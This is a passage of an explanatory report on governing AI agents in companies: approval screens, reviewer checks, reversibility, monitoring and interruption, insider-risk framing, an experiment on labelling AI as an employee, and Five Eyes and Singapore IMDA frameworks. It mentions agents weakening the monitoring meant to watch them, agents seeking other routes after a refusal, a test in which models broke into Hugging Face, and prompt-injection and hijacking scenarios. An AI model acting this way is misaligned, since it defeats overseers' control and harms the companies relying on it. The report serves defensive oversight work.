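The remaining requests have to be clear. IMDA advises keeping them short, stating the risk, and avoiding long logs and raw data. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. That helps a user who can't read the command, but if the same model writes both the command and the explanation, a hidden instruction could distort both. Payment requests would be safer if the finance system filled in the amount, the account and any recent changes from its own records.

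*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes four designs for an approval screen, and the altered bank account shows how they differ. On a conventional screen, the clerk would see only a request to pay Harlow Paper. The second design adds the action's details, here the amount of £12,000 and the account number, which matches the record. The third adds the relevant policy and a chronological log, where she could find the account change among the thirty steps if she read that far. The fourth contains the same facts as the third but links them to show their combined consequence. She could see in one message that the payment goes to an account the agent changed at 9:40, and that company policy requires a phone call to the supplier first.

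For more complicated work, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, a company can require reviewers to write a reason for each decision. That would slow them down and make them think, though a tired reviewer can paste the same reason every time.

Long waits for approval can also lead people to bypass it. If the 40 agents raise 30 requests at nine o'clock and one person handles them at two minutes each, the last agent waits an hour. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, describes similar delays for whole projects. In interviews for a report by Amazon Web Services (AWS), executives described two-week AI experiments that might wait a month for approval, and some teams had stopped asking. An employee whose urgent invoice is stuck in a slow queue may likewise find a way to pay it without approval.

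### Checking the reviewers

IMDA suggests tracking how long reviewers take to respond and how often they reject or change an agent's actions (the override rate). A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and very short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

Neither the override rate nor the response time means much alone. In the invented company, reviewers check the flagged 2% of actions and stop 75% of the harmful ones among them, which gives an override rate of 15% (18 out of 120). If equally careful reviewers checked all 6,000 actions, their rate would be about 0.4%, because so few of the actions are harmful. An override rate can also fall because the agent has improved. Response times are somewhat easier to interpret, since nobody can compare a bill with a purchase order in three seconds. But a reviewer who knows her manager sees the times can wait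 half a minute and then click without checking.

Test errors give more direct evidence. The company adds requests it knows to be wrong, such as a payment to an altered account, and counts how many the reviewers stop. The payment system has to block these test payments even if someone approves them. A reliable figure requires many tests. A reviewer who stops 15 out of 20 has a measured rate of 75%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. After 200 tests with the same success rate, the range narrows to 68–81%. Four tests a day among the 120 flagged requests would provide 200 in ten weeks.

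A careful reviewer can still miss mistakes if she doesn't know enough to judge the work. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering skill to review it. X0PA, a company that sells recruitment agents, trains users to recognise situations that its agents handle badly, such as an applicant with an unusual career path. Expertise could also fade over time. IMDA warns that agents may take over the entry-level tasks that teach new staff a job. A company whose clerks no longer process invoices may eventually have nobody who can tell when the agent has processed one wrongly.

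### Making actions reversible

If a company can undo an action, someone can usefully review it afterwards. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, which it extended after the PocketOS incident, works this way. The invoice agent could put payments into a batch that the bank sends at four o'clock, so the clerk can remove any of them before then. An agent that writes to customers could leave its emails in an outbox for 15 minutes.

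A delay helps only if someone looks in time. If nobody opens the batch before four, the payments still go out unchecked, only later. Delays also don't suit all work, since a customer waiting for an answer in a chat window won't wait 15 minutes. And some effects spread before anyone reverses the original action. If an agent wrongly lowers a customer's credit limit, a clerk can restore it in a moment, but by then the sales system may have cancelled the customer's order.

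Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* regarded writing, deleting and system-level access as risky, but they also considered the possible consequences and whether they could recover from them. The study suggests that software makers should show in the prompt whether an action is recoverable. The clerk would need to think much less about "delete 300 records, restorable for 30 days" than about "delete 300 records permanently", so she could save her attention for permanent deletions.

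### Watching and interrupting an agent at work

When nobody approves an agent's actions beforehand or can undo them afterwards, the company has to notice problems while the agent is still working. Companies may not be ready to do this. O'Flaherty (2026) writes in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases of agents acting outside their intended scope.

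A monitoring system starts with a log of what the agent does, and IMDA recommends giving priority to high-risk activities such as financial transactions. Software checks the log against set limits and flags events such as an attempt to open a forbidden system or too many repeated calls to the same software tool. It can also look for patterns that differ from the agent's usual behaviour. The company decides in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one halts the agent until a person has reviewed it.

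Suppose the invoice agent goes wrong and makes a £2,000 payment every five seconds. If a manager takes ten minutes to respond to an alert, the agent will have made 120 payments totalling £240,000 by then. A rule in the payment system that caps the total at £20,000 would stop the agent after ten payments, in less than a minute. People can set that rule and investigate what triggered it, but software has to apply it.

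Software can do more than stop an agent or let it continue. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways to interrupt one. The examples apply them to the invoice agent.

| Interruption | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause | Hold the run while someone checks a supplier's new account |
| Escalate | Send an unusual payment to the finance manager for a decision |
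| Narrow | Let the agent go on reading invoices but take away its power to pay |
| Modify | Replace the account number in the request with the one on the supplier list |
| Defer | Hold the payment until the warehouse confirms delivery |
| Roll back | Restore a supplier record that the agent changed |

The software can also take earlier steps into account. In Tallam's example, once an agent has read confidential material, it may not send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. Under that rule, the personnel agent from earlier could email recruiters until it opened the salary files. In Tallam's tests, the central program made each decision in under ten millionths of a second, so checking every step need not slow an agent noticeably. Those tests covered only that program, without a live agent, and they don't show whether a company could write rules that would detect trouble.

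Blocking one action may not end the attempt. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for other paths after someone refuses a permission request. Three smaller payments to the same supplier after a refused one should therefore raise a more serious alert than the refusal did. IMDA also advises refusing actions by default when no supervisor is reachable or when the agent tries something that no approval policy covers. This is safer than allowing them, but an agent that works at night will sometimes stop until morning.

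An emergency stop needs preparation too. An agent halted between paying a bill and recording it leaves a payment with no ledger entry, and the next run may pay the bill again. Before the agent is restarted, someone at the company has to get a list of completed payments from the payment system and compare it with the ledger.

IMDA also suggests having agents monitor other agents, which would help when logs are too long for a person to read. However, a monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same things, much as two agents can both approve a fraudulent invoice. An agent may also interfere with the monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. An agent should therefore have no permission to change its monitor's settings or delete logs, even if its job is to maintain the company's other software.

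### Managing an agent like a privileged insider

Companies already have people, such as payroll managers and database administrators, who could do great damage with their ordinary access. Security staff call this danger insider risk, and it covers honest mistakes and stolen passwords as well as theft. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models as insider risks too. Constantin (2026) reports his reasoning in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Nadella argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, and he doesn't assume that the models are malicious.

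Nadella would use the methods companies already apply to insiders, such as establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and containing the damage. He wants these controls to sit outside the model, and he wants an authorised person to be able to pause the model or shut it down in the middle of a task. He also thinks no model should check its own work. In his view, people must be able to read a model's reasoning, but this isn't enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. IMDA similarly warns reviewers about relying on the agent's stated reasons.

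Comparing a model to an employee helps separate ability from authority. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights over the company's treasury account just for being brilliant. A company that connects a model to its bank because the model drafts well has confused the two. Microsoft sells identity and security software, so it would benefit if companies took this advice, but the advice agrees with what IMDA and most of the security researchers recommend.

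The comparison with employees fails on deterrence. A payroll manager who diverts a payment risks her job, her reputation and possibly prison. An agent has no pay or career to lose. The company can switch it off, but that gives the next agent no reason to behave better. Deterrence also lets companies give people more access than they need. The payroll manager can open anyone's salary record, and her employer relies partly on her knowing that she would get in trouble for looking up her neighbour's. With an agent, the company has to block any access the agent doesn't need, so an agent should have narrower permissions than a person who does the same job.

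An agent also differs from an employee in how its failures spread. If one of 40 clerks falls for a forged email, the other 39 may still notice something odd. Forty agents running on the same model may all fall for it within minutes. The AWS report advises starting an agent under human approval and giving it more autonomy once it proves reliable, like "probation for a new hire", with the option of reducing that autonomy again. Unlike a new hire, though, an agent may pass probation and have its underlying model replaced by the vendor the following week. The company would need to repeat at least part of the probation after each update.

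In some respects, a company has more control over an agent than over an employee. It can record everything the agent does, test it on a thousand sample invoices before giving it a real one, and withdraw its access immediately, without notice or a disciplinary hearing. A company that supervises agents only with the measures it uses for staff would miss these advantages.

Training might partly replace deterrence by making a model less inclined to break rules. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of such rules for its own models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models. The code's overriding aim is to keep people in meaningful control of AI, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct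 promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). Among other things, the code forbids models to conduct offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight.

Microsoft was not yet using the draft code in training when it published the draft. It planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the revised version for models from 2027 onwards. Even then, the code will apply only to Microsoft's models, and customers can't easily check how well a model has learned it. If the training works, the invoice agent should hit its payment limit less often, but the finance department would be unwise to raise the limit because of the code alone.

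## Does presenting AI as an employee weaken human review?

Nadella compares AI models to employees to argue for tighter limits on them. Other writers on management take the comparison further and want companies to train, evaluate and retire agents much as they do staff. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a joint report from MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, makes this case. It draws on interviews with 11 executives and a survey of 2,102 people in 116 countries, 76% of whom viewed agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool.

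### The case for managing agents like workers

Much of Ransbotham and colleagues' argument is about control. A company owns its tools and can predict what they will do. Workers may have goals of their own, so the company manages them through contracts, incentives and oversight. An AI agent belongs to the company but can behave unpredictably, so they conclude that it needs the kind of supervision a worker gets. It may also improve as staff adjust it to the company's data, or become less accurate as conditions change, so someone has to keep assessing it.

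They ask managers to settle which decisions each agent may make, and to let the technology, personnel and business departments renegotiate this regularly. They also propose an "HR for agents" function that would test new agents, review their accuracy and bias, retrain them and eventually retire them. For the invoice assistant, this could mean a trial on last year's invoices, a quarterly error review, and a named person who cancels its credentials when the company stops using it. Fuller (2026) makes a similar argument in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* and adds that treating agents more like employees improves adoption.

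The survey is weak evidence that this approach works, because it records how people see agents, not the results of different ways of managing them. BCG, which sponsored the research, sells advice on AI. Ransbotham and colleagues warn that companies treating an agent like a new hire will underestimate the infrastructure required. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI*, a summary of the report, omits that warning.

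Most of these measures are sound software management, and a company could adopt them all without giving its agent a human name or a job title. According to Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, leaders who present AI as an employee also expect this to make the technology feel less foreign to staff, or to show investors and customers that the company is ambitious about AI.

### AI on the organisation chart

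Some companies even list AI agents on their organisation charts. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in personnel and finance departments for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Of these, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts, and 31% said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. An executive at a logistics company described an agent with a job description and performance targets, "just like anyone else".

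The 23% may overstate how many companies treat AI as staff. The question also covered workflow charts, and showing software as one step in a workflow is ordinary documentation. Managers who answered yes were also more likely than the others to say that their organisation presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%) and that it discourages AI use (18% against 9%). Some respondents may have tended to agree with whatever the survey asked, although large companies do send mixed messages.

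The practice can also provoke staff. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees", but it withdrew part of the plan after criticism (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*).

### An experiment with three labels

About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues invited the same managers to review five documents in 20 minutes. Personnel managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budget documents, all with planted errors. One job description required more than ten years' experience for an entry-level post, according to State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026).

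The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of where the drafts came from. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The rest read the same about Alex, a human employee. The drafts were identical in all three groups.

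Of the 857 managers who completed the experiment, 813 passed an attention check. Among those 813, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers who saw the tool label caught about 41% of the planted errors, and those who saw either employee label caught almost the same share.

The differences appeared among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. The table shows these managers' results, and its last column shows the label's effect on everyone else. The AI employee figures are the tool figures plus the estimated effect of the label.

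| Outcome | AI on the chart: tool label | AI on the chart: AI employee label | No AI on the chart: change from tool to AI employee label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% | +1.5 points |
| Flagged passages that were real errors | 70% | 62% | −1.2 points |
| Managers who asked for a further review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | −3.1 points |
| Accountability managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | +0.5 points |
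| Accountability managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | +1.7 points |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant.

Wiles and colleagues attribute the pattern to who feels responsible. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool regards it as their own work, as they would a spreadsheet, and expects to check it. When an employee drafts the budget, the manager can feel that any mistakes are the employee's. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles suggests that people who started calling their spreadsheet Steve might eventually believe that Steve had made their mistakes. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, quotes a manager whose colleagues ask about their company's agent, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

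The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The managers divided accountability after finishing the review, so the experiment can't show that feeling less responsible made them check less carefully.

### Were the extra reviews a bad sign?

Nearly every manager asked for a further review when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers tied reward tickets to the request. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half.

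The extra requests under the AI employee label, which Wiles sees as passing the work on, were often the right decision. In organisations with AI on the chart, the label increased the share of managers whose choice suited their actual performance by about 17 percentage points. However, the requests did not fit the managers' own estimates of their performance any better. The managers probably just asked more often, in a game where most people did poorly enough to benefit from asking, rather than becoming better judges of their own work.

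A second review could also catch much of what the first one missed. Suppose that every request leads to a second review, which catches 37% of the remaining errors. The two reviews together would catch about 49% of the planted errors under either label, because more documents would get a second review under the AI employee label. With that label, the company would pay for 22 more second reviews per 100 managers. If the second reviewer also sees the AI employee label and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total would fall to about 45%.

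### Why the reported figures differ

Wiles and colleagues report that the AI employee label reduced error catching by 16%, but that figure comes from a score that also penalises false alarms. Recall is the share of planted errors that a manager flags. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that mark real errors. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

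For example, a manager who flags ten passages and finds seven of 20 planted errors has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.35 and an F1 score of 0.47. Five more false alarms would lower the F1 score to 0.40, even though the manager caught the same seven errors. Among managers with AI on the chart, the label lowered the F1 score by 0.069 from 0.44, or 16%. It lowered recall by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%.

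BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* says the researchers' Harvard Business Review article put the fall at 18%. That is closer to the fall in recall, so the figure probably measures errors caught, perhaps in a slightly different version of the analysis. A Japanese blog post, AIオジイLab.'s *「AI社員」って何さ。給料も払ってないのに* (2026), repeats a 17% figure from a December news report. All these figures amount to six or seven fewer errors caught per hundred planted.

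More seriously, BCG attributes the 18% to a study of more than 1,200 managers without mentioning that the effect was limited to organisations with AI on their org charts. Rogelberg leaves this out too. A reader of either would expect the label to weaken review in any company, but across the whole sample it lowered the share of errors caught by less than half a percentage point.

Wiles and colleagues found no significant effect of the AI employee label on managers' job worries, although Rogelberg reports that managers who received the label worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. The link to worry and mistrust came from Wiles and colleagues' survey and concerned how managers' own leaders already talked about AI. Leaders at a company with anxious staff might talk that way for other reasons.

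### How firm is the finding?

Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered this trial on 6 January 2026, three days before the experiment opened, so that readers could check whether the researchers chose their outcomes after seeing the data. Wiles and colleagues date the experiment to January 2025, but this must be a misprint, since the ethics approval dates from December 2025. The researchers planned to recruit 1,400 managers and expected to analyse about 790, or about 260 for each label. The final sample of 813 is close to that plan.

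However, the public part of the registration doesn't mention organisation charts or list accountability as an outcome, although Wiles and colleagues describe that outcome as pre-registered. The researchers also did not balance the three groups on whether managers' organisations had AI on the chart. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers had planned the comparison that produced the main result. This matters because a trial with no overall effect can still show a difference in some subgroup by chance, especially if the researchers test several.

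The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI on the chart, that is about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. The label's effect on errors caught differed by 8.6 points between organisations with and without AI on the chart, but the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 16 points. The evidence of a difference is stronger for further reviews, at 25 points with a plausible range of 8 to 42. For accountability, the differences between the two kinds of organisation are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

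Several details make it less likely that the result is due to chance. Managers answered the question about charts before they saw any label, so the label can't have influenced their answers. The human employee label led to no similar fall in errors caught, which suggests that managers were not just less careful with anyone else's work. Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by daily AI use, company size and whether they worked in the technology industry, and didn't find the same pattern in any of these comparisons.

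But the researchers could randomise only the labels, not which organisations had AI on their charts. Those organisations also differed in other ways; for example, their managers tended to be less senior. The experiment therefore can't show that adding an agent to the chart would make a company's managers less careful. Wiles and colleagues think the label takes effect once a company's formal structure makes it believable. That is plausible, but something else about these organisations could also explain the result.

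HCAMag reports that a revised version of the paper appeared in July, again with a 16% fall. The revision covers the same experiment, so it isn't a replication. A stronger test would recruit new managers and assign the labels separately within organisations that do and don't list AI on their organisation charts. Fuller's argument suggests the opposite effect, but it isn't based on a test of whether managers catch more errors when they treat an agent like an employee.

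### What a company can conclude about names and access

Wiles and colleagues define an AI employee as an agent with a formal role, which may include access to data and some authority to act. Their experiment changed only how the AI was described. ALEX-3 had no credentials and took no actions, and its documents resembled the output of the drafting version of the invoice assistant. The result is therefore evidence against the employee label, but not against giving an agent a separate identity in the company's systems. The company can keep "invoice-agent" in its payment log and still remove "Maya from Accounts" from the screen where the clerk checks the payment.

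The experiment also did not test how the label affects someone who supervises a more autonomous agent. These managers knew they were looking for errors, and the AI took no actions while they read. Someone who watches an agent make payments all day might respond more strongly to a human name, or might stop noticing it after a week.

The label's effect is small compared with the number of errors managers missed under every label. Even when the AI was labeled a tool, they missed almost six in ten, perhaps partly because they had only four minutes for each document. A company that renames its agent but still has a clerk approve two hundred payments a day hasn't addressed the larger problem.

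The experiment gives little evidence that the employee label helps staff accept AI. The label did not increase managers' desire to adopt AI tools, though about 90% of those given the tool label already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. It did make managers about 11 points more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, but only about a third of those given the tool label were comfortable with having an AI agent on the organisation chart.

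Kropp told Fortune that the researchers are not advising companies against putting agents on the organisation chart or naming them, but he wants companies that do so to expect a change in behaviour and manage it. The paper recommends giving each agent an accountable human owner, setting minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and making sure that further reviews don't replace the manager's own check. These precautions are sensible, but the experiment did not test whether any of them would offset the label's effect.

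A company that wants to keep the employee label could run its own test by planting errors and randomly varying the label reviewers see. It would need about 700 planted errors under each label to reliably distinguish a 37% catch rate from a 30% one, and more if a few reviewers handle most of the errors. At four planted errors a day, the test would take well over a year, much longer than removing a human name from an approval screen, which might take an afternoon.

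## What do government frameworks for agents ask of companies?

What a company calls its agent is a small part of governing it. In 2026, governments began to publish detailed advice on the other parts. Two of the main documents differ on how much an agent should be allowed to do. Cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) tell companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Singapore's IMDA accepts riskier uses, such as payroll, if the company limits the agent's powers and decides where a person must approve its actions.

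### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It was the first Five Eyes cyber security guidance specifically on agents, according to *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The guidance is for companies that build, sell or use agents, and it sorts the risks into five categories. The right-hand column below applies each category to the invoice agent.

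| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | It can edit supplier records, though it only needs to read them |
| Design and configuration | The company sets up or connects the agent insecurely | The payment system checks the agent's permissions only at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent misreads its goal, takes a harmful shortcut, deceives people or follows an attacker's instructions | Told to clear overdue bills, it pays ones that the company disputes |
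| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and software tools | A lookup agent invents a delivery record, and the payment agent relies on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which decision or component caused an outcome | Three agents contribute to a wrong payment, and each log covers only part of the work |

The agencies illustrate design and configuration risks with a hypothetical company whose agent sorts customer-support tickets and looks up account details:

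1. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier. It doesn't properly review what the component can reach, and it grants broad access when the system starts.
2. An attacker breaks into the scheduling component.
3. The agent relies on saved permission decisions instead of checking each request, so the attacker can use sensitive account-management functions.
4. The company hasn't properly separated this agent from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those.
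5. The attacker gains access to data and manipulates money.

All of this can happen without the language model making a mistake. A fresh permission check at step 3 could have kept the attacker out of the account functions, and proper separation at step 4 would have protected billing and refunds. A company that tested only whether the agent answered tickets correctly would have missed both weaknesses. The agencies invented the case, so it isn't evidence of how common such attacks are, but PocketOS lost its data through a similar problem, a credential that allowed more than its intended use.

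### What the agencies recommend

The agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise companies to secure agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, listed this recommendation first in its release notice. The agencies also warn that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work well for agents. These positions are compatible because a firewall works the same way whether a person or an agent sends the traffic, while separation of duties works only if two logins represent two independent judgements.

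One recommendation is to keep a registry of every approved agent, its cryptographic identity and the roles it may perform. Systems refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and staff regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. These checks would catch credentials that still work after a pilot project is abandoned. They wouldn't catch an agent that uses a clerk's login, because the payment system would identify it as the clerk. A company therefore has to stop agents from impersonating staff before it can rely on a registry.

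The agencies also recommend phased deployment, which resembles the probation AWS suggests but also widens the agent's access step by step. Singapore's Government Technology Agency did something similar with coding agents, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. From October 2025 it let only its own staff use them, only for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside software tools. During that phase it built central logging, drew up a list of approved connections and had testers attack the safeguards. The next phase extends the agents to developers in other agencies and later to contractors.

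A trial period is better at revealing common faults than rare ones. If an agent goes wrong once in 10,000 runs, a trial of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. After the trial ends, the company still needs to limit the damage a single run can do.

To separate duties, the agencies suggest giving agents distinct roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the invoice process, one agent could read bills, another could make payments, and a third could assign the work without doing either. An instruction hidden in a bill would then reach an agent that can't pay, although that agent might still pass a false account number to the one that can. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and adding a person's approval for high-stakes ones. Like an agent's approval of a payment it entered itself, the agents' agreement means little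 unless at least one of them checks an independent source.

By default, an agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. This is hard because, as the agencies acknowledge, developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, not to recognise the limits of their knowledge. An agent that confidently misreads a bill won't stop, but the surrounding software can halt the run in some predefined uncertain cases, such as a missing purchase order or a changed bank account. The agencies also want designers or operators, never the agent, to define approvals.

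### Singapore's four dimensions

IMDA published the first version of its framework in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the responsible ministry's launch statement, presents it as an extension of the country's general AI framework of 2020. Version 1.5 followed in May, with a further update in June, and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions:

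- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The company decides whether a task suits an agent, then limits the agent's software tools, permissions and autonomy.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It allocates responsibilities, chooses the points where a person must approve an action, and checks that the reviewers remain effective.
- **Implement technical controls and processes.** It builds limits into the system, tests whole runs before launch, monitors the agent afterwards and reviews any changes.
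- **Enable end-user responsibility.** It tells people what the agent can do and whom to contact if it fails, and trains staff to supervise it and keep their own skills.

The company is meant to revisit earlier parts of the framework as it learns more. If monitoring reveals strange behaviour, for example, it should reassess the risks and perhaps tighten the limits on the agent.

### Deciding whether a task suits an agent

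IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely something is to go wrong and how bad the result would be. The table applies IMDA's factors to the version of the invoice agent that pays bills without approval.

| Factor | What it affects | The self-paying invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Severity | Low, because payments have to be accurate |
| Access to sensitive data | Severity | It sees suppliers' prices and bank details |
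| Access to outside systems | Both | It reads emails from strangers and sends instructions to a bank |
| Range of actions | Severity | It can make payments and change the ledger |
| Reversibility | Severity | The company may not get a wrong payment back |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | It chooses its own steps |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Exact matches are simple, but part-deliveries and disputes are harder |
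| Use of an outside provider | Likelihood | The risk is higher if a vendor runs the agent and discloses little |
| Complexity of the whole system | Likelihood | Low for one agent, higher if several pass work to each other |

The agent does badly on every factor that affects severity. IMDA notes that fixed-rule software suits some tasks better, and it would probably suit much of this one. A conventional program could pay the bills that exactly match a purchase order, and the agent could read the rest and prepare them for the clerk.

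However, IMDA doesn't say how much weight each factor deserves or what total would rule out an agent. Two companies could fill in the table identically and still disagree about whether to let the agent make payments. IMDA leaves each company to decide whether the risk remaining after its precautions is tolerable. That suits a framework for many industries, but it also lets a company that badly wants the agent conclude that the risk is acceptable.

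### Duties inside the company and at its vendors

Under IMDA's framework, the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for its actions. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, while security teams set minimum protections and look for weaknesses. Users must follow the company's policies and report problems.

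The professional services firm PwC Singapore divides responsibilities more specifically for a system that drafts internal reports. The owner of the use case confirms that the business needs the system and that people oversee it properly. A risk team advises on access and controls. The developers monitor changes to the underlying model, so that users don't have to, and subject specialists approve the drafts. An invoice agent would need a similar list, with a named person responsible for retesting the agent when the model changes.

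Several outside companies may also contribute to one agent, such as a model developer, a platform operator and suppliers of software tools. IMDA advises the deployer to clarify each party's obligations in contracts, particularly on security, performance and data protection. The deployer should ask vendors what their agents can do and how they handle data, and look for technical features such as narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of software-tool use. If a vendor doesn't provide these features, the deployer can choose another product, build its own agent or give the agent a narrower task.

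*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) concludes that Singapore's approach centres on the companies that deploy agents rather than the laboratories that develop models. This makes sense because the deployer knows what each payment is for and controls access to its own bank account. But a small firm has little power to negotiate with a large vendor, so it may have to accept standard terms or do without the product.

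The pharmaceutical company MSD uses a measure that depends less on negotiation. By default, it allows an agent built into a vendor's product to work only within that product. Under such a rule, an agent in accounting software could flag a suspicious bill but couldn't access the company's email or bank account to deal with it.

### A payroll agent in practice

One of IMDA's case studies covers work similar to the invoice agent's. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that provides data-privacy infrastructure, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. The agent calculates gross and net pay and compulsory contributions, validates expense claims, cross-checks account details and pays the salaries. IMDA calls the process high-stakes because it involves personal data and financial transactions.

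Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation for that run only. It specifies which employees' records the agent may access, the contribution rates, and the limits and eligible categories for expense claims. It also caps the combined bank transfer at total base salaries plus a margin.

Employees' identity numbers, salaries and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of computer hardware that protects the data and programs inside it. All calculations with sensitive data happen there. The agent receives only reference codes and general reasons for flagging an item. It might be told that a claim under code 4471 exceeded a limit, but not whose claim it was. Someone who tricked the agent into revealing all the information it had received would therefore get no salaries or account numbers.

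Every action the agent requests also passes through this protected area, which compares it with the director's authorisation. The system blocks anything outside the authorisation before it takes effect, whether the cause is a mistake or a malicious instruction. It records each step, including blocked attempts, in a log designed to reveal tampering.

Suppose base salaries come to £400,000 and the director allows a margin of 5%, which sets the ceiling at £420,000. The system would block a transfer of £600,000, but the agent might still pay £15,000 in false expense claims if each claim fell within the permitted categories and amounts. The agent would be acting within its authority, as the invoice agent does when it pays for goods that never arrived.

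IMDA's account doesn't mention anyone approving the finished transfer. If nobody does, the company depends on limits that the director set before the agent had processed any claims. A final approval screen could show which payments differ most from last month's, and a person might notice an odd claim that broke no rule. The case study also gives no figures for payroll runs, errors or blocked actions, so readers can't tell how well this promising design has worked.

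### The invoice agent under both frameworks

The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA agree about much of the engineering. Their main difference is in the first row of the table.

| Question | Five Eyes guidance | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent pay suppliers by itself? | Probably not, since payments are hardly low-risk | Yes, if the company limits the risk to a level it can tolerate |
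| How much access should it have? | The minimum for its task, with a check at each request | The minimum for its task, and generally no more than the person authorising it |
| When must a person approve? | Before any high-impact action | At points the company chooses, such as payments above a set amount |
| What happens in an unclear case? | The agent stops and refers it to a person | The system refuses new kinds of action that no approval policy covers |
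| How should the company introduce it? | In phases, starting with low-risk tasks | Gradually, by limiting its users, software tools and systems |
| What about vendors? | Verify outside components and keep a registry of trusted ones | Agree on duties in contracts and ask for transparency and security features |

Both frameworks would probably allow the drafting version, although the bank details on the form might make even that task sensitive. It is less clear whether the Five Eyes guidance would allow the approval version. The introduction tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but later pages recommend human approval for actions such as deleting critical records, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks should never be able to attempt.

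Those approvals could be a safeguard in case an agent strays from its low-risk task, which the agencies also want companies to have mechanisms to prevent. Alternatively, the low-risk rule could apply only at the start, and the agencies advise in their conclusion that companies begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally. The company would have to stop at the drafting version under the stricter reading, but under the looser one it could move to the approval version once the agent had proved reliable.

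In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It advised companies to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope", which is closer to the looser reading. The directorate stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test, which may explain why its advice wasn't stricter after such a serious incident. Its notice refers readers to the joint guidance without amending it, so the word "only" in that guidance still applies.

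IMDA is also more cautious than the table suggests. It advises against using unmodified OpenClaw, an open-source agent launched with limited security controls, in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. In another of its case studies, a private bank owned by OCBC uses agents to draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, but people make all the decisions. This is much closer to the version of the invoice agent that drafts than to the one that pays invoices itself.

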